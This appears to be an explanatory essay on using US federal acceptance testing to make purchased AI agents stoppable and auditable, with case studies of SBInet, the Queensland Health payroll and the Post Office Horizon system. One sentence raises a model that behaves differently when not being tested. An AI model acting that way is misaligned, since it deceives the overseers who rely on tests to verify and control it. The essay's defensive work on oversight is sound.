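# Acceptance testing in government contracts and the controllability of AI systems

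## How the government accepts what it buys

In acceptance testing, a buyer checks a product against its contract before taking ownership. In United States federal procurement, an official who accepts a product acknowledges that it conforms to the contract, and the government then loses most of its rights to complain. The official can refuse a product found not to conform. Agencies have long used this power over goods such as ammunition and aircraft parts, and they could also use it over artificial intelligence.

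Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI agent, a program that runs on a language model and reads claims, looks up records and issues payments without waiting for a clerk at each step. The agency wants proof that its staff can stop the agent. The supplier has demonstrated a stop button, but the demonstration didn't show whether the button works while dozens of payments are in progress, how long the agent takes to halt, or what happens to a half-made payment. A demonstration also doesn't bind the supplier to anything. To do that, the agency needs a contract that requires the agent to be stoppable and names a test for it, and the test has to happen before an official accepts the product. Whether a buyer's power to refuse such a system can make it controllable therefore depends first on how acceptance works.

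### From requirement to payment

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, covers quality and acceptance in *Part 46* (2026). *Part 46* defines acceptance as the act by which an authorised government representative takes ownership of goods, or approves specific services as partial or complete performance of the contract.

The process starts well before the product exists, when the office that needs it writes the technical requirements and prescribes the inspections and tests. The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and change the contract, then puts them into the solicitation and the contract. At the benefits agency, the claims managers and engineers therefore have to define "stop" before suppliers bid. If they leave the definition out, the contracting officer will have no grounds for rejecting an agent that cannot stop.

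The supplier has first responsibility for inspection. *52.246-2 Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (2026), a standard Federal Acquisition Regulation clause for fixed-price purchases of goods, requires the supplier to maintain an inspection system acceptable to the government, keep records of every inspection and its outcome, and offer only goods that it has inspected and found to conform to the contract. The government may also inspect and test the goods wherever and whenever practicable, including during manufacture, but it has no duty to do so.

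Part 46 defines testing as the element of inspection that determines the properties of a product, including its functional operation, by applying "established scientific principles and procedures". Timing how long a program takes to halt easily fits this definition, but judging whether a model is trustworthy fits less well because nobody has an established procedure for measuring trustworthiness. Contracts can also reserve some tests for the government, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation gives ballistic tests of ammunition and simulated service tests as examples. A stop test run by agency staff would closely resemble a simulated service test.

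When the supplier thinks the product is ready, it tenders the product, or formally offers it for acceptance. The government then accepts or rejects it. A supplier that tenders a rejected product again must disclose the earlier rejection, and the contracting officer may charge the supplier for the extra testing. Officials should ordinarily finish their quality checks before accepting a product, and they normally record acceptance by signing a certificate on a receiving report. Title to goods passes on acceptance unless the contract provides for an earlier transfer.

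A rejection notice must give reasons and go out promptly, because without timely notice the law may in some cases imply acceptance. An agency should take this risk seriously if it uses a new AI agent on live claims while its testers are still deciding whether to accept it.

Under a fixed-price contract, the government ordinarily pays for work after accepting it, so its bargaining position is strongest just before the official signs the acceptance.

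### When the product fails a test

The contracting officer should reject anything that does not conform "in all respects" to the contract, though the supplier ordinarily gets a chance to repair or replace the product at its own expense if it can do so within the delivery schedule. If the supplier does not promptly correct or replace rejected goods, the government may have someone else do the work and charge the supplier, or terminate the contract for default.

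If repair within the schedule is not possible, the decision turns on how serious the fault is. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has three grades:

- A critical nonconformance is likely to create hazardous or unsafe conditions for people who use, maintain or depend on the product, or to prevent performance of a vital agency mission.
- A major nonconformance is not critical, but is likely to make the product fail or to materially reduce its usability for its intended purpose.
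- A minor nonconformance is not likely to reduce usability materially, or is a departure from established standards with little bearing on effective use.

These definitions leave room for argument about a defective stop function. On an armed drone the fault is surely critical. On the benefits agent, a supplier could argue that the fault is minor because the product still processes claims, which is its intended purpose. The classification affects who can accept the product and on what terms. The local contract administration office may accept a product with a minor fault on its own authority, usually without a price change. To accept one with a critical or major fault, the contracting officer needs technical advice that the product is safe to use and will do its job, a reasoned recommendation, and the agreement of the office responsible for the technical requirements. The officer must also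 obtain a price reduction or some other consideration. An agency could prevent the argument by writing into the contract that failure of the stop test is a critical nonconformance. Part 46 makes the contracting office responsible for establishing how significant a nonconformance is, and it seems to allow that office to do so in advance.

The contracting officer may accept a product even with a critical fault if the officer decides, for reasons such as economy or urgency, that this is in the government's best interest. In urgent cases, the officer may receive the supporting advice orally, with written confirmation afterwards. The officer can also conditionally accept a nonconforming or incomplete product, which the supplier must then correct or complete by a set date. In that case the government withholds part of the price, which should generally be at least enough to cover the estimated cost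 of the correction and the related profit.

Withholding the estimated cost of repair is sensible for a missing component, but that amount looks much too small for a safety function. Repairing a stop command might take an engineer a week, and the cost of that week is unrelated to the losses from an agent that nobody can halt. The rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so an officer could withhold more, but has to document the basis for the figure.

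For a few kinds of equipment, the Pentagon does not leave the decision to the contracting officer. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* (2026), the head of the design control activity must approve accepting any nonconforming critical safety item for an aircraft or ship. (Department of War is the Defense Department's current name, and a class deviation is a standing instruction to use different text from the codified rule.) An agency worried about pressure to meet a launch date could similarly give an engineer a veto over accepting any AI system that fails its stop test.

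### What acceptance ends

The supplier is responsible for any defect found before acceptance, whether or not the government has inspected. Paragraph (k) of clause 52.246-2 makes acceptance conclusive, so the supplier is not responsible for defects found later unless the defect was latent, there was fraud or a mistake so gross that it amounts to fraud, or the contract has a different rule. In those cases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation lets the government require correction or replacement at no increase in price, or demand repayment of an equitable part of the price.

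Where no exception applies, the government can do little more than ask the supplier to fix a defect found after acceptance. The Department of War has a procedure for such defects when they appear to be the supplier's fault and no current warranty or other contractual remedy covers them. The contracting officer must notify the supplier in writing and request a free repair, and may accept consideration "if offered".

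A good deal therefore depends on what counts as latent. Clause 52.246-2 has no definition of the term, and Part 46 has only the circular one that a patent defect is any defect existing at acceptance that is not latent. The working definition comes from the boards of contract appeals, the tribunals that hear disputes between agencies and their suppliers. A law firm's digest of the decisions, Cohen Seglias' *Latent Defects*, reproduces the elements that the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals set out in Herley Industries in 1971. The government has to establish that

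- the defect existed at the time of final acceptance,
- it was hidden "from knowledge as well as sight", and
- the exercise of reasonable care could not have discovered it.

The board added that a defect is not latent if an ordinary examination or test would readily reveal it, even if no one carries out the test. In Herley, the defect was in the composition of a metal, and the board held that it was patent because the government had ready access to a laboratory that analysed metals.

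If a contract specifies a test that would have found a defect, the defect is generally patent. In one case in the Cohen Seglias digest, the specifications provided for x-ray inspection of welds, and the government took the x-rays only after it had accepted the work. The rule has exceptions. In Kaminer Construction, in 1973, a court upheld a finding that sixteen undersized bolts among the 11,967 in a structure were a latent defect, even though the contract specified a torque-wrench inspection that would easily have caught them. A visual check had been reasonable in the circumstances. An agency would be unwise to rely on such an exception. If its contract contains a stop test and its staff skip the test to meet a launch date, the agency has probably accepted any fault the test would have found.

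The government has more success with defects that only long use reveals. In Keco Industries (1971), many sealed clutch assemblies failed only after running longer than the required 500 hours. The board called the defect latent because a test long enough to expose it would have used up the part. Relying on the supplier's word can also help the government's case. In Jung Ah Industrial (1978), a laboratory was available to check whether wall panelling had been treated against fire, but the board still found the defect latent because the supplier had given assurances on the invoice and in person.

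Boards expect more testing when an item is critical, when its specification is detailed, or when the supplier has never made a similar item. A custom agent built by a young company to handle benefit payments would probably call for thorough testing on all three grounds. Behaviour that a model shows only when it is not being tested is a harder problem, because part of the defect is that it does not appear in tests.

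The parties can avoid much of this by using the exception at the end of paragraph (k), "as otherwise provided in the contract". They usually do so with a warranty, which gives the government a right to have defects corrected even after acceptance. A contract could also provide that, even after acceptance, the agency may reject any later version of the agent that fails the original stop test. But warranties cost money, and for many purchases the Department of War allows one only if the chief of the contracting office approves it and the expected benefits outweigh the cost.

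### Commercial products and services

The rules described so far work best for goods made to a government specification. An AI agent will often be a commercial product that the supplier also sells to other customers, and the government's checks on commercial products are weaker. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an agency buying a commercial product relies on the supplier's existing quality assurance system instead of doing its own inspection and testing before tender, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect during production. For commercial services, the agency relies on the supplier for all the inspection and testing needed before tender. Commercial purchases normally use their own standard terms in place of clause 52.246-2. Contracting officers also leave out the clause that requires some other suppliers to report nonconforming items to a database shared by government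 and industry.

The reliance rule covers only the period before tender. No contract may bar the government from inspecting, so the agency can still run its stop test between tender and acceptance. But it usually cannot see how the supplier built and tested the product, so it has only the finished product to judge by.

Software is hard to judge that way, and Part 46's category of complex items helps explain why. Complex items have quality characteristics "not wholly visible in the end item", and the parties must establish conformance progressively, through measurements, tests and controls during purchasing, manufacture and operation. Whether an agent will halt in the middle of a long chain of actions seems to be such a characteristic. For complex items, the regulation calls for higher-level quality standards such as ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. But an AI agent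 can be both complex and commercial, because the two classifications are separate. The rule for commercial items then points the contracting officer towards trusting the supplier's system, the rule for complex items points towards following the work closely, and neither expressly takes priority.

More AI purchases are likely to fall under the commercial rules. In June 2026, lawyers at the law firm Schwabe described a proposed rewrite of FAR Part 7 that would require contracting officers to look first to commercial products and services on existing government-wide contracts, then to other commercial offerings, and only then to custom work.

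Unlike goods, services often have no single moment of delivery. A supplier that hosts a model on its own servers and charges by the month hands over nothing that an inspector could examine once and sign for, and it may replace the model during the contract. The government therefore checks services as they are performed. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies should prepare a quality assurance surveillance plan alongside the statement of work, specifying which work needs surveillance and how it will be done. Performance-based contracting, in which the agency buys a measured result and leaves the method to the supplier, relies heavily on these plans. The contracting officer can also assign values to individual tasks, so that the price drops by a known amount if the supplier fails at one. Department of War contracting officers should prepare a surveillance plan for service contracts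 and, unless they used simplified procedures, must address the need for one in the contract file.

This is promising for a hosted AI agent because the agency could repeat the stop test every month or after every change of model. But if the agent counts as a commercial service, the agency again leaves testing before tender to the supplier and has to rely almost entirely on the surveillance plan. Other transaction agreements, which agencies often use for prototypes, fall outside most of the FAR, so the only acceptance procedure is whatever the parties write into the agreement.

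### The overhaul of 2025–26

The version of Part 46 that currently applies depends on the agency. In April 2025, Executive Order 14275 directed that the FAR contain only provisions required by statute or essential to sound procurement. The FAR Council, which issues the regulation, first published model text that agencies could adopt at once through class deviations and left formal rulemaking for later, according to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), a law firm's running guide. Taft's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Has Begun* dates the new Part 46 to August 21, 2025. Contracting officers at the Department of War have had to use it in place of the codified text since February 1, 2026.

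The changes look modest for acceptance testing. Schwabe's *Part 46* (2025) compares the old wording with the new. The definitions of acceptance, conditional acceptance, testing and the grades of nonconformance are unchanged, and the sections on nonconforming work and on acceptance keep their places in the structure. "Shall" becomes "must" almost everywhere. The council removed a sentence about government personnel performing or directing inspections, but kept a policy with much the same effect. It also appears to have removed the policy paragraph on relying on commercial suppliers' quality systems, while keeping the operative section that tells agencies to do so.

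The deletion of the section on the supplier's responsibilities matters more for AI. Among other things, that section required suppliers to keep evidence that the product conforms, when the contract called for it, and to give that evidence to the government. Clause 52.246-2 still requires suppliers of goods to keep inspection records, but an agency that wants any other kind of evidence now has more reason to ask for it expressly.

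The final rule is not out. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, described the rules it proposed in June 2026 as the first of three releases. Part 46 is not on the list published for that release by the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small firms within government. It is also not in the second release, of September 18, which brought the total to eight of twelve planned rulemakings, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expected the remaining four before the end of the year. Until the council finishes, the old Part 46 remains in the regulations, but agencies that have adopted the deviation use the new one.

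The June proposals for the FAR include a sunset rule. Schwabe explains that any section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the council renewed it. Part 46 cites a statute for relying on commercial suppliers' quality systems but none for the section on rejecting nonconforming work, so the buyer's right to refuse such work could have weaker legal support in a future review. The revised Part 1 is more encouraging. According to Wiley's guide, it lets acquisition staff assume that they may use a practice in the government's interest if no law forbids it and the FAR does not address it. An agency that wants to add a stop test to a contract should therefore not need to wait for the regulation to include one.

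### Override, interruptibility and auditability

Part 46 provides a procedure for checking whether a purchase meets the contract's requirements, but the agency has to write those requirements. For an AI system, the requirement of interest here is controllability, which combines three properties.

Override is an authorised person's power to replace or reverse a system's decision before it takes effect. A correction made after that is an appeal. At the benefits agency, a supervisor who sees that the agent is about to deny a claim can change the result before the claimant receives a letter.

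A system is interruptible if it stops on command, within a stated time, and in a safe state. An agent that stops at once but leaves two hundred payments recorded as sent when the bank never received them meets only the first two conditions.

A system is auditable if an outsider, such as an inspector general or a court, can reconstruct from records what it did and on what inputs, usually without help from the people who built it. The standard FAR clause does not provide for this, because it requires only records of the supplier's inspections. Those records do not show which claims the agent paid on a given day. The contract therefore has to require the supplier to deliver operating logs.

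A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, an agent may keep perfect logs of its payments even though nobody can stop them. The contract therefore needs a separate requirement for each property, and each requirement needs six parts so that an official can verify it and act on the result. The table shows the six parts for the benefits agent's stop function, using invented figures.

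| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | What the system must do | The agent halts on command and leaves no payment half made |
| Operating conditions | The circumstances in which it must do so | 200 claims open, an ordinary staff account, one outside database offline |
| Test method | Who does what, and how often | Agency staff give the command at random moments in 300 runs on a copy of the live system |
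| Threshold | The result that counts as a pass | Every run halts within five seconds |
| Holder of the evidence | Who keeps the records, and in what form | The agency keeps the logs in a format it can read without the supplier |
| Consequence of failure | What the buyer may then do | Critical nonconformance: rejection, and a retest at the supplier's expense |

The test method and the threshold need to be set together, because the meaning of a clean result, one with no failures, depends on the number of trials. If the agent fails to stop with probability *p* on any one run, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 300 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. An agency that could tolerate only one failure in a thousand would need about 3,000 clean runs. The calculation also assumes that the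 test runs resemble real use, and a supplier allowed to choose the operating conditions can meet almost any threshold by choosing undemanding ones.

The contract needs to name who holds the evidence, because the supplier will often run the servers, and an agency that has to request its logs from a company it is in dispute with may get them late or incomplete. The contract also needs to state the consequence of a failed test. Otherwise the contracting officer has to fall back on the general rules on nonconformance, under which the supplier can admit that the stop button failed and still argue that the fault is minor.

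## Tests changed during testing in SBInet and the Queensland payroll

An acceptance criterion protects the buyer only while it stays as written. A border surveillance network in Arizona and a public health payroll in Queensland, Australia, both went through long programmes of contractual testing. Both performed badly, and in each case officials and suppliers responded by changing the tests or the standards. People could alter a stop test for an AI agent in the same ways.

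### What SBInet's tests were meant to show

The Secure Border Initiative Network, or SBInet, was meant to be a "virtual fence" along the border with Mexico. It combined towers carrying radar and cameras, sensors in the ground, and software that merged their signals into one picture for Border Patrol agents. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, hired Boeing to build it in September 2006. The first version, Block 1, was for two areas near Tucson and Ajo, Arizona, that covered 53 miles of the 1,989-mile border.

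The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined SBInet's testing in *Secure Border Initiative* (January 2010). It approved of the overall sequence of tests. Component qualification tests checked each part, such as the radar, against its own requirements. System qualification tests checked the design as a whole, and a system acceptance test would check that the installed system performed as predicted on site. Finally, the Border Patrol and independent testers from the Army would run an operational test.

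The weakness was in who ran these tests and when. Boeing wrote the plans for the qualification tests and was responsible for carrying out both those tests and the acceptance test, with government staff as witnesses. Border Patrol agents tried the system for about a week in spring 2009, but only at a field test site. The operational test, the Border Patrol's first full trial of the system at the deployment site, was to come after acceptance, when a buyer has usually lost most of its rights to complain.

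### Rewriting the procedure

GAO's auditors reviewed the logs of the qualification tests and found that testers had departed from the written procedure in all 12 of the system test cases and in 211 of the 299 component test cases they ran, or 72% of all the cases. Some changes were trivial, such as correcting the colour of an indicator light, but testers also rewrote the entire procedure for showing that the system collected network security logs. In another test they crossed out a step confirming that sensor detections had arrived, and wrote by hand that nobody had tested those sensors.

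An independent contractor that the government had hired to check the testing found a worse case, in which testers had shortened the radar's scanning time, reduced the area it scanned, ignored everything outside a small predetermined patch, and passed the test on that basis. In April 2009 the program office complained to Boeing that changes to the system tests seemed "designed to pass the test" rather than to find out whether the system met its requirements.

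The complaint is a little odd, because the government's own witnesses had generally approved such changes. No written procedure governed edits to a test in progress, but officials told GAO they had an understanding with Boeing. Test staff could correct typing errors, insert missing steps and make technical adjustments if Boeing's testers, its quality assurance officer and the government witness all agreed beforehand. GAO found that the teams mostly followed this understanding. But the witness had to decide on the spot whether a handwritten step still tested the original requirement, and the understanding included no standard for that decision.

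Many of the edits were probably necessary. One printed procedure, for a feature that locks an idle workstation, gave the delay as 20 minutes in one line and 15 in another, and also included a check for a three-minute screen-saver setting. Testers replaced four of its steps with two pages of handwriting. Program officials blamed a tight schedule, a lack of dry runs, and ambiguous requirements that testers and procedure writers interpreted differently. Customs and Border Protection conceded that the changes were excessive, but maintained that those to the system tests were largely procedural and did not affect what the tests verified. The records make this claim hard to check. GAO estimated that only 32% of the component test cases listed the inputs needed to run them and only 37% fully described the test environment, so an outsider would struggle to repeat the tests.

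A contract could have blocked the bad edits and still allowed the useful ones by requiring a dry run before the formal test and freezing the procedure after the dry run. Testers could still correct a mistake during a formal run, but that run would not count. The supplier would have to repeat it after someone outside the test team had approved the revised procedure. In the benefits agent's stop test, this rule would disqualify a run in which a tester closed all but five of the 200 open claims before giving the command, a change much like shrinking the radar's search area.

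### Lowering the threshold

Even a test run exactly as written proves little if the buyer has already lowered the pass mark. GAO reported in May 2010 that the program office had relaxed the thresholds for all three of SBInet's key performance measures in November 2008, during component testing. The required probability of detecting an item of interest, such as a person or a vehicle, fell from 95% to 70%, as did the required probability of correctly identifying it. The system has to detect an item before it can identify it, so the two probabilities multiply. The original standard implied that SBInet would correctly identify about 90% of items of interest (0.95 × 0.95), and the new one implied 49% (0.70 × 0.70). Required availability dropped from 95% to 85%, which raised the permitted downtime from about 18 days a year to about 55, excluding planned maintenance.

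The program office also reduced the number of component requirements from 1,286 to 880 between October 2008 and September 2009. Some of these cuts were reasonable. Officials said that some requirements were duplicates or badly written, and that many were dropped when the department decided to use its existing network instead of a new one from Boeing, which GAO praised. The waivers and deviations that excused 125 requirements are harder to defend. The radar was supposed to distinguish people from vehicles and could not, so the office granted a deviation. Testing also showed that the radar had a range of at most 10 kilometres instead of the required 20, and officials planned to address this with another deviation.

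Changing a requirement can bypass the safeguards for nonconforming products, including the rule that the government must obtain a price reduction or other consideration for a major fault. If the program office first cuts the required range to 10 kilometres, the same radar conforms and there is no fault to excuse. To prevent this, a contract could list a few thresholds that the parties may lower only through a signed modification. The modification would have to state what the government receives in return and include written agreement from the office that will use the system.

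The Secretary of Homeland Security froze funding for SBInet work beyond Tucson and Ajo in March 2010. By May the department had committed about $1.02 billion to SBInet, according to GAO's *Secure Border Initiative* (October 2010). The Secretary cancelled the programme in January 2011 because it did not meet standards of cost-effectiveness and viability, as Stana (2011) told Congress on GAO's behalf in *Border Security*, rather than because of a failed test.

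Two months later, the Army's testers reported that the Tucson system detected and identified items of interest at rates below the initial acceptance benchmarks, and that operators had to sort through thousands of false radar returns a day. They judged the system "not operationally suitable" because of its low reliability, according to a later GAO report.

Block 1 still had some value. Border Patrol officials told Stana and his colleagues that it was considerably better than what they had before. By Boeing's figures, it was available more than 96% of the time in one week of January 2011, which would have met even the original threshold. The Army's testers, however, concluded that it made only a slight difference to interdictions.

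### Relaxing the severity rule in Queensland

Queensland hired IBM as prime contractor to replace the payroll system for its health department, which employed about 78,000 people. The new system was due to go live in September 2008 but didn't until March 2010, and some staff then went unpaid while others were overpaid. A newly elected government ordered an inquiry into what had happened under its predecessor. The inquiry examined 60 witnesses over 36 days of public hearings, according to the premier's statement to parliament, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, Report* (Newman, 2013). The commissioner, a retired judge, was hard on both the state and IBM in his findings, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013).

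The project had a clear exit rule for user acceptance testing, the stage at which a customer checks that a system does what its staff need. The payroll could not leave this stage with any open defect graded Severity 2, usually the second most serious grade. Late in 2009 IBM gave notice that it could not satisfy this rule in time to deliver the complete system by December 18. The causes it cited included defects that other companies had not fixed, the time needed for retesting, and disagreement over how to classify some items.

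People can get around an exit rule like this by regrading a Severity 2 defect as Severity 3, so that it no longer counts, or by changing which grades prevent the system from leaving testing. IBM and the state disagreed about the grades and then changed the rule. A contract amendment called Change 208 allowed the system to leave testing with Severity 2 defects as long as a "comprehensive management plan" covered them. The amendment described the milestones as "reviewed and amended", which Chesterman called euphemisms for "relaxed". This resembles conditional acceptance, except that a management plan does not by itself hold back any of the supplier's money.

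SBInet's grading of defects was weak in a different way, because most defects had no grade. Testing and development turned up 1,333 defects between March 2008 and July 2009, and GAO found that new ones generally appeared faster than Boeing resolved old ones. The number still open rose from 24 to a peak of 330 in March 2009, then fell unevenly to 240. The program office left the grading to Boeing. The two most serious grades of software defect had to be fixed before the next test could begin, but 801 of the 1,333 defects, nearly all of them hardware faults or departures from the design, were ungraded. Officials said that they treated departures from the design as "must-fixes" anyway, but several hundred hardware defects still had no stated priority.

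A better contract would define each grade by the defect's effect on users and have the buyer's staff or an independent tester assign the grades. Ungraded defects would count as serious. The contract should also name the failures that block acceptance whatever their grade. These would include any defect that leaves staff unpaid, for a payroll, and any failure to stop, for the benefits agent.

### Pressure on the official who signs

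A year before it relaxed the severity rule, Queensland had obtained the strongest test clause in either project. Officials doubted that IBM's system would work, so in November 2008 they attached a condition to a contract amendment, Change 129. IBM had to pass two tests by November 30, one of how long the system took to process the payroll and one of how it applied the awards that set employees' pay. If IBM failed, the amendment would be void from the start and IBM would be in default.

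The state then extended the deadline three times, finally to December 23. IBM still had not passed the payroll performance test. The state began to negotiate another amendment, Change 184, instead of enforcing the condition. The parties signed the amendment in June 2009, and the state paid IBM A$9 million in connection with it, a sum Chesterman called well above the original contract price.

The senior official who authorised Change 184 did not know about the earlier condition and had relied on what junior officers gave her. She told the inquiry she had expected the amendment to secure a functional system, but accepted that nothing in the document required one. Chesterman called her failure to inform herself a "miscarriage of responsibility".

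Change 184 set a new go-live date of November 2009. Another amendment moved it to March 2010, apparently because the state did not want to switch payrolls close to Christmas. By then the project was eighteen months late. Change 208 allowed the system to go live with open Severity 2 defects, and the state launched it with known faults and incomplete testing. The long delay and the repeated payments probably made a further postponement very hard to propose.

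The inquiry said the payroll was expected to cost about A$1.2 billion over the next eight years, as quoted in *Evidence of Testing* (Ross, 2013), a post on a software testing firm's blog. That figure includes the ordinary cost of running a payroll as well as repairs, so the loss from the failure was smaller. Even so, the inquiry placed the project "in the front rank of failures in public administration in this country".

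At an earlier stage, SBInet's officials had put the schedule ahead of reviewing test plans. GAO found that they accepted one plan because reviewers had not commented for several days. They rejected another plan and began the test the same day without a corrected version. They approved a third plan five months after its test.

The way the government paid Boeing also reduced the pressure to get tests right. Most task orders reimbursed Boeing's allowable costs and added a fee, so a failed test did not in itself stop payment, and the government could have to pay for the retest. On one $146.9 million order, the fee was originally meant to depend on performance, but after the scope and schedule changed, the government never made the final assessment and switched to a fixed fee.

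A contract can make concessions harder by providing that silence never counts as approval, that no test begins without an approved plan, and that a failed test automatically suspends payment. But the buyer and the supplier can still agree to amend any of these terms, as the parties did to escape the automatic consequence in Change 129. The buyer therefore also needs an internal rule about who may sign amendments. The rule could allow only an official outside the project to grant an extension after a failed test, and only after reading the results.

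### Unstable requirements

Both suppliers had reason to complain that their customers kept changing what they wanted or had never properly written it down. Boeing's network operations component went through a critical design review, which is supposed to settle the requirements before building starts. GAO found that after the review, 39 of the component's 90 interface requirements were removed and two new ones were added. SBInet officials also skipped dry runs and, for one test plan, waived a review period that the contract required. Some of the rewriting during tests was therefore a late correction of the government's own work.

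In February 2009, five months after the Queensland payroll was originally due to go live, the parties were still arguing about how it would connect to the finance system. State officials believed that because IBM had agreed to deliver a payroll, it had to deliver one that paid people correctly, even if they had not told it everything it needed to know. Chesterman called this "folly". He accepted that the shifting scope had made it very difficult for IBM to build and test the system, but he also found that IBM was content to leave the scope vague because it could charge for each later change. iTnews' *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry* reported his conclusion that the state should never have appointed IBM as prime contractor.

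These complaints show a limit of stricter test terms. If a contract freezes a muddled requirement, the supplier may have to build the wrong thing, or may fail a test that no sensible product could pass. Chesterman thought that a project of this size needed an agreed traceability matrix from the start, which is a table linking every business requirement to its design and to the test that checks it. The table also has to be accurate. SBInet's test plans included such tables, but the one for the network operations component linked 28 of its 100 requirements to the wrong tests.

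A contract could require both sides to sign the matrix before testing starts. If the buyer later changed a requirement, the supplier would get more time and money for that item, and the other tests would stay the same. In Queensland, the parties instead bundled disputes about scope, delay and price into large amendments. Chesterman found it impossible to tell how much of the A$9 million for Change 184 related to the finance connection.

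### Giving up the claims

A buyer that has accepted a bad system may still sue for breach of contract or use the threat of a suit to get repairs. Queensland twice weakened its ability to do so. Chesterman found that Change 184 gave away "valuable rights" of the state without proper consideration of what they were. After the payroll failed, the state chose to negotiate with IBM rather than terminate the company's services, and gave up its claims against IBM in a supplemental agreement.

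Chesterman discussed factors behind that decision, including IBM's threat to sue and the fear of being left with a payroll system that nobody supported. Confusion over scope probably also made the state's legal position look weaker. He judged that officials had not investigated the risks properly, and that ending IBM's services would not have risked a catastrophic collapse.

A contract could have eased the fear of losing support by requiring the supplier to keep supporting the system at set rates during any dispute, and to hand over whatever another company would need to take over. The state could then have pressed its claims without risking the next pay run. A separate term could make any release of claims invalid unless it lists each claim, estimates its value and is signed by a government lawyer from outside the project. The parties could amend that term too, so the government would do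 better to put the same limit in its rules on who may settle claims.

An agency would need guaranteed support even more if its AI agent ran on the supplier's servers, because in a dispute the agency could lose the agent as well as the people who repair it.

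## Acceptance of the Post Office Horizon system despite doubtful records

A buyer in a dispute also needs records that show what the system did. The British Post Office's contract for Horizon, its branch accounting system, required the supplier to keep an extensive audit trail. The Post Office used those records to prosecute the people who ran its branches, although the records often could not show whether a person or the software had caused a shortfall.

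ICL Pathway, later part of Fujitsu, built Horizon for about 18,500 post offices. Sub-postmasters, who ran branches under contract, entered transactions at a counter terminal and completed a weekly cash account summarising the branch's business. When the account showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually expected them to pay it. It wrongly accused more than 900 of them, according to the BBC. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), brought by 555 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects.

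The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a statutory public inquiry, has published the contracts and many internal papers. Volume 1 of its final report, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), covers the human impact and compensation. The rest had not been published by mid-2026, when Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said publication was possible in September at the earliest, but unlikely then. The contract papers and witness statements therefore remain the best evidence on how the Post Office accepted Horizon.

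### Grades and thresholds

The Post Office and ICL Pathway signed the *Codified Agreement* (1999) in July 1999, after the Benefits Agency, Horizon's other original customer, had withdrawn. The acceptance schedule, which the inquiry published as *Acceptance Procedure for Core System*, graded each fault by the acceptance criterion it breached. Failing an essential criterion was a high-severity fault, failing a highly desirable one was medium, and failing a merely desirable one was low. Horizon would not pass if testing left

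- one or more high-severity faults,
- more than 20 medium-severity faults, or
- more than 10 medium-severity faults under any one acceptance specification, a document describing a set of tests.

Low-severity faults did not count towards these limits, however many there were.

ICL Pathway graded the faults first, as Boeing did on SBInet, but the Post Office could refer disagreements to a named independent expert. It could also veto the expert's decision on certain grounds, including serious harm to the integrity of its accounts or to its ability to deal accurately with sub-postmasters. A fault counted as resolved only after ICL Pathway had corrected it and repeated the relevant part of the test, unless the Post Office waived this in writing. If Horizon failed, ICL Pathway had three months to correct it and then had to submit the whole system for testing again. If it failed a second time, the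 Post Office could terminate the contract.

These terms were stronger than those for SBInet or the Queensland payroll, and at first they worked. During a live trial in about 300 branches, the Post Office recorded faults and refused to accept the supplier's grades for them. When a software upgrade failed to reach about a tenth of the trial branches on time, the Post Office graded the fault high, while ICL Pathway graded it "none".

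### Missing transactions and frozen screens

Acceptance incident 376 concerned the accounts themselves. Horizon sent the Post Office each branch's individual transactions every day, and separately sent the cash account that the branch system had compiled. The two should have matched, but the counter software sometimes saved a transaction without its start time or its mode (the field that distinguishes, for example, a sale from a reversal). The program that collected transactions rejected these incomplete entries, so they appeared in the cash account but never reached the Post Office's central records.

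The Post Office's *Report on Acceptance Incident Number 376* (1999) counted 89 mismatches in 20 branches one week and 2,451 in 67 branches the next. Scaled to the whole network, the second figure would have been about 150,000. A mismatch did not necessarily leave a branch short of money, but the cash account also missed some transactions, so neither record was a reliable check on the other.

ICL Pathway's first fix was to fill in the missing fields. It took the start time from the end of the previous transaction and always entered the mode as "Serve Customer". An auditor could then have received a record that looked complete without knowing which entries were guesses. The Post Office rejected the fix because the contract required ICL Pathway to reconcile the two records itself. ICL Pathway's controls had not found the mismatches. The Post Office had found them through special checks, which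 it could not keep up once all the branches were using Horizon.

Incident 298 covered terminals that froze and had to be restarted. The Post Office counted 126 restarts in 323 branches in one week, and estimated that at this rate the lost counter time would cost £5.7 million a year nationally. It had to count calls to the help desk because ICL Pathway had not given it the system log that recorded restarts. According to the report, staff might have been learning to restart their terminals without calling, so the true number could have been higher.

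Sub-postmasters in the trial were worried too. Their feedback included a warning that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999*.

### Acceptance by supplemental agreement

On August 20, 1999, the parties agreed that Horizon had not achieved acceptance, but they limited the retest to certain parts of the system and restricted the faults that the Post Office could raise. On September 24 they signed the *Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999), under which acceptance "shall be deemed to have been achieved" that day. Thirteen incidents were still open, including 298 and 376.

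This conditional acceptance gave the Post Office some protection. Between early October and mid-November, ICL Pathway had to keep mismatches to no more than 0.6% of cash accounts and ensure that no cause it had reported as fixed recurred. It also had to meet targets for restarts and for the help desk. If it missed any of these requirements, the Post Office could postpone the next stage of the rollout, due to start in January 2000 after a winter pause. ICL Pathway also agreed to cover certain losses that the Post Office suffered because a new accounting control was not yet in place.

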